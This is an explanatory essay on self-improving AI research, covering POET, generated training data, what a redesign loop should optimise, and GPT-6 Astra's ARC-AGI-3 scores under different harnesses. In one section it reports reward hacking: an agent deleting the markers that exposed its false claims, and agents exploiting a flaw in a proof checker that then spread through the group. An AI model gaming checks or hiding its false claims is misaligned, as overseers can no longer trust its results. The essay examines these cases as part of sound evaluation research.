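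An AI-generating algorithm would instead search over architectures, learning rules and the environments in which a system learns. Clune considers the environments the hardest and least studied of the three. Self-play belongs with them, since a player's opponents are part of its environment. But the rest of that environment never changes, and Clune argues that no amount of self-play in Go or virtual football will teach an agent to drive or write poetry.

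POET, a program that Clune helped to develop, changes the world as well. It trains simulated walking robots on obstacle courses:

1. It starts with an easy course and a network that controls the robot, and trains the network there.
2. Once the robot does well, it copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap.
3. It tries the existing networks on the new course and keeps the course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them.
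4. A copy of the best network moves to the new course and trains there, while training continues on the old one.

Networks can also move between courses later, so one that learned a better way of walking elsewhere may replace one that is stuck with a poor way. POET's worlds are still narrow. People chose a simulator with hills, gaps and stumps, so it will never produce a door or a swimming pool.

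Clune and his colleagues also had one neural network generate training data for another. The second network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster than with real examples, though the generated images were unrecognisable to people. A data-generating network could in principle create whole worlds, but Clune expected that to be much harder.

In a complete AI-generating algorithm, self-play and redesign would be parts of one process. The system would create a task, let learners of different designs practise it, and use the results to choose both the next designs and the next tasks. Searching over architectures, learning rules and environments together matters because the best learning rule depends on the conditions. AutoML-Zero, for instance, found something like dropout only when data was scarce. The drawback is that a joint search can take a great deal of computation, since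 trying 100 architectures with 100 learning rules in 100 environments would take a million training runs.

By 2026 each part exists separately:

| Part | Example | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | ASI-ARCH writes new attention layers | The template, training data and tests |
| Learning rules | DiscoRL finds a rule that works in unfamiliar games | The games, their scores and the outer loop |
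| Environments | POET builds courses; Absolute Zero sets its own programming problems | The simulator or programming language, and the check |

Generated environments have probably had the most practical effect. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks. Genewein and colleagues also report that the later stages of language model training, which often use synthetic practice tasks and curated data, have started to use as much computation as the initial training on text, or more. But none of these systems searches for architectures, learning rules and environments together. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune also worked on, rewrites only its scaffold.

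In 2019 Clune thought this approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though he was very unsure. In 2026 he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that raised more than $650 million to build an AI that sets and solves its own research questions. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that Clune gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five. These odds are for self-improvement, which may or may not lead to general intelligence, and Clune is building a company on it.

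### What the loop should score

The rules of Go give self-play an exact result after every game, but researchers have no agreed score for generality. Clune thinks that even if they had one, trying to maximise it would probably fail, because the score would give no information for most early candidates. In an example he borrows from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, nobody could breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that did best on IQ tests, because they would all get zero.

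Selecting for a higher score can also lead away from the goal. Someone trying to invent the microwave oven by rewarding devices that heated food slightly faster would have ended up with better stoves, because the crucial step came from radar research. Clune argues that ambitious discoveries usually depend on steps that look irrelevant to the goal at the time.

A loop that optimises a substitute for general ability may improve only the substitute. Suppose a benchmark score is half general ability and half familiarity with that type of question. Redesign A raises general ability by 4 points and doesn't change familiarity, so the score rises by 2. Redesign B lowers general ability by 1 point but raises familiarity by 10, so the score rises by 4.5. The loop selects B, so the system that designs the next successor has less general ability than before.

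Systems can also cheat. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent removed the markers that revealed its false claims. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a fault in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

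Few evaluation methods are more exact than proof checking, so looser scores are likely to be easier to exploit. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification".

Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways forward. AI could write new tests as fast as systems master the old ones, for instance by having one model set problems for another. Or the loop could optimize for an open-ended goal that seems to demand general intelligence, such as scientific progress. The first approach still needs some assurance that the tests measure generality, while the second gives slow and infrequent feedback.

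Clune prefers a loop that keeps producing new challenges and systems that can meet them, without scoring the systems for intelligence. He expects that general intelligence will eventually emerge and that people will recognise it. But the loop still needs a way to choose which challenges to keep, and in 2019 Clune called the reward for that choice a wide-open question. OMNI-EPIC (2024), a later system he worked on, uses language models to judge whether a new task is interestingly different from earlier ones. This is practical, but it makes the search depend on judgment the models learned from human writing.

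Chollet's definition of intelligence also complicates testing in a redesign loop. He wants tests to use tasks that a system's developers did not know in advance, since otherwise they could build in the answers. When AI 1.0 designs AI 2.0, AI 1.0 is one of the developers, so the tasks must be new to both AI 1.0 and AI 2.0. Each round of selection makes the old tasks less useful as a test.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

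ARC-AGI-3 is the closest thing to a large-scale test of Chollet's idea. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released it in March 2026. It puts a system into games with no instructions, so the system has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines success as matching human efficiency, measured in the number of actions, on games the system has never seen.

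*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the score falls with the square of the number of actions. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes three times as many gets a ninth. Thinking between actions does not lower the score.

Early results favoured learning from experience. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best AI system in a July 2025 preview used reinforcement learning and a convolutional network, and scored 12.58%. The best frontier model at the full release scored 0.5%, though on a different set of games. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on which software connected it to the games (the harness).

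According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter, but it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

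TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter, Astra still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where the two settings were again preserved reasoning and compressed histories.

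The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, not the architecture, since both runs used the same model. The higher score, from the run with the adapter, arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, who remember the reasoning behind their last move when they play a game. But widely repeated comparisons of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used scores from different harnesses.

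On the Standard harness alone, Astra still scored about 55 points higher than Sol. The improvement could come from a new architecture, a better learning rule, more computation or practice on thousands of generated games of the same kind. OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture or training data, so outsiders can't tell which of these caused it. DeepMind could separate such causes for AlphaGo Zero because it trained four networks on the same games. An equivalent test here would train Sol's design and Astra's design on both models' data, with equal computation. If the architecture was responsible, researchers would still need to know whether a person or an AI had designed it.

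Because Astra's design and training are secret, its results don't show which of the three positions is right. Supporters of present designs can cite it as evidence only if it uses such a design. Supporters of learning from experience would need to know how much of its training was practice in games. ARC Prize also observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. This somewhat resembles the world model LeCun asks for, but an ordinary transformer might have learned to do it from the right training.

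The score also does not establish how intelligent Astra is by Chollet's definition, because counting actions measures the experience a model needs inside a game but not the knowledge it brings. If Astra had trained on many similar games, the denominator in the simplified formula would be much larger than its few actions suggest. ARC-AGI-3 also has an offline competition in which each entry must include everything it needs and run on one graphics processor for up to nine hours. These entries are far weaker than Astra, but if their makers publish the code and training data, other researchers can retrain them and find out what the design contributed.
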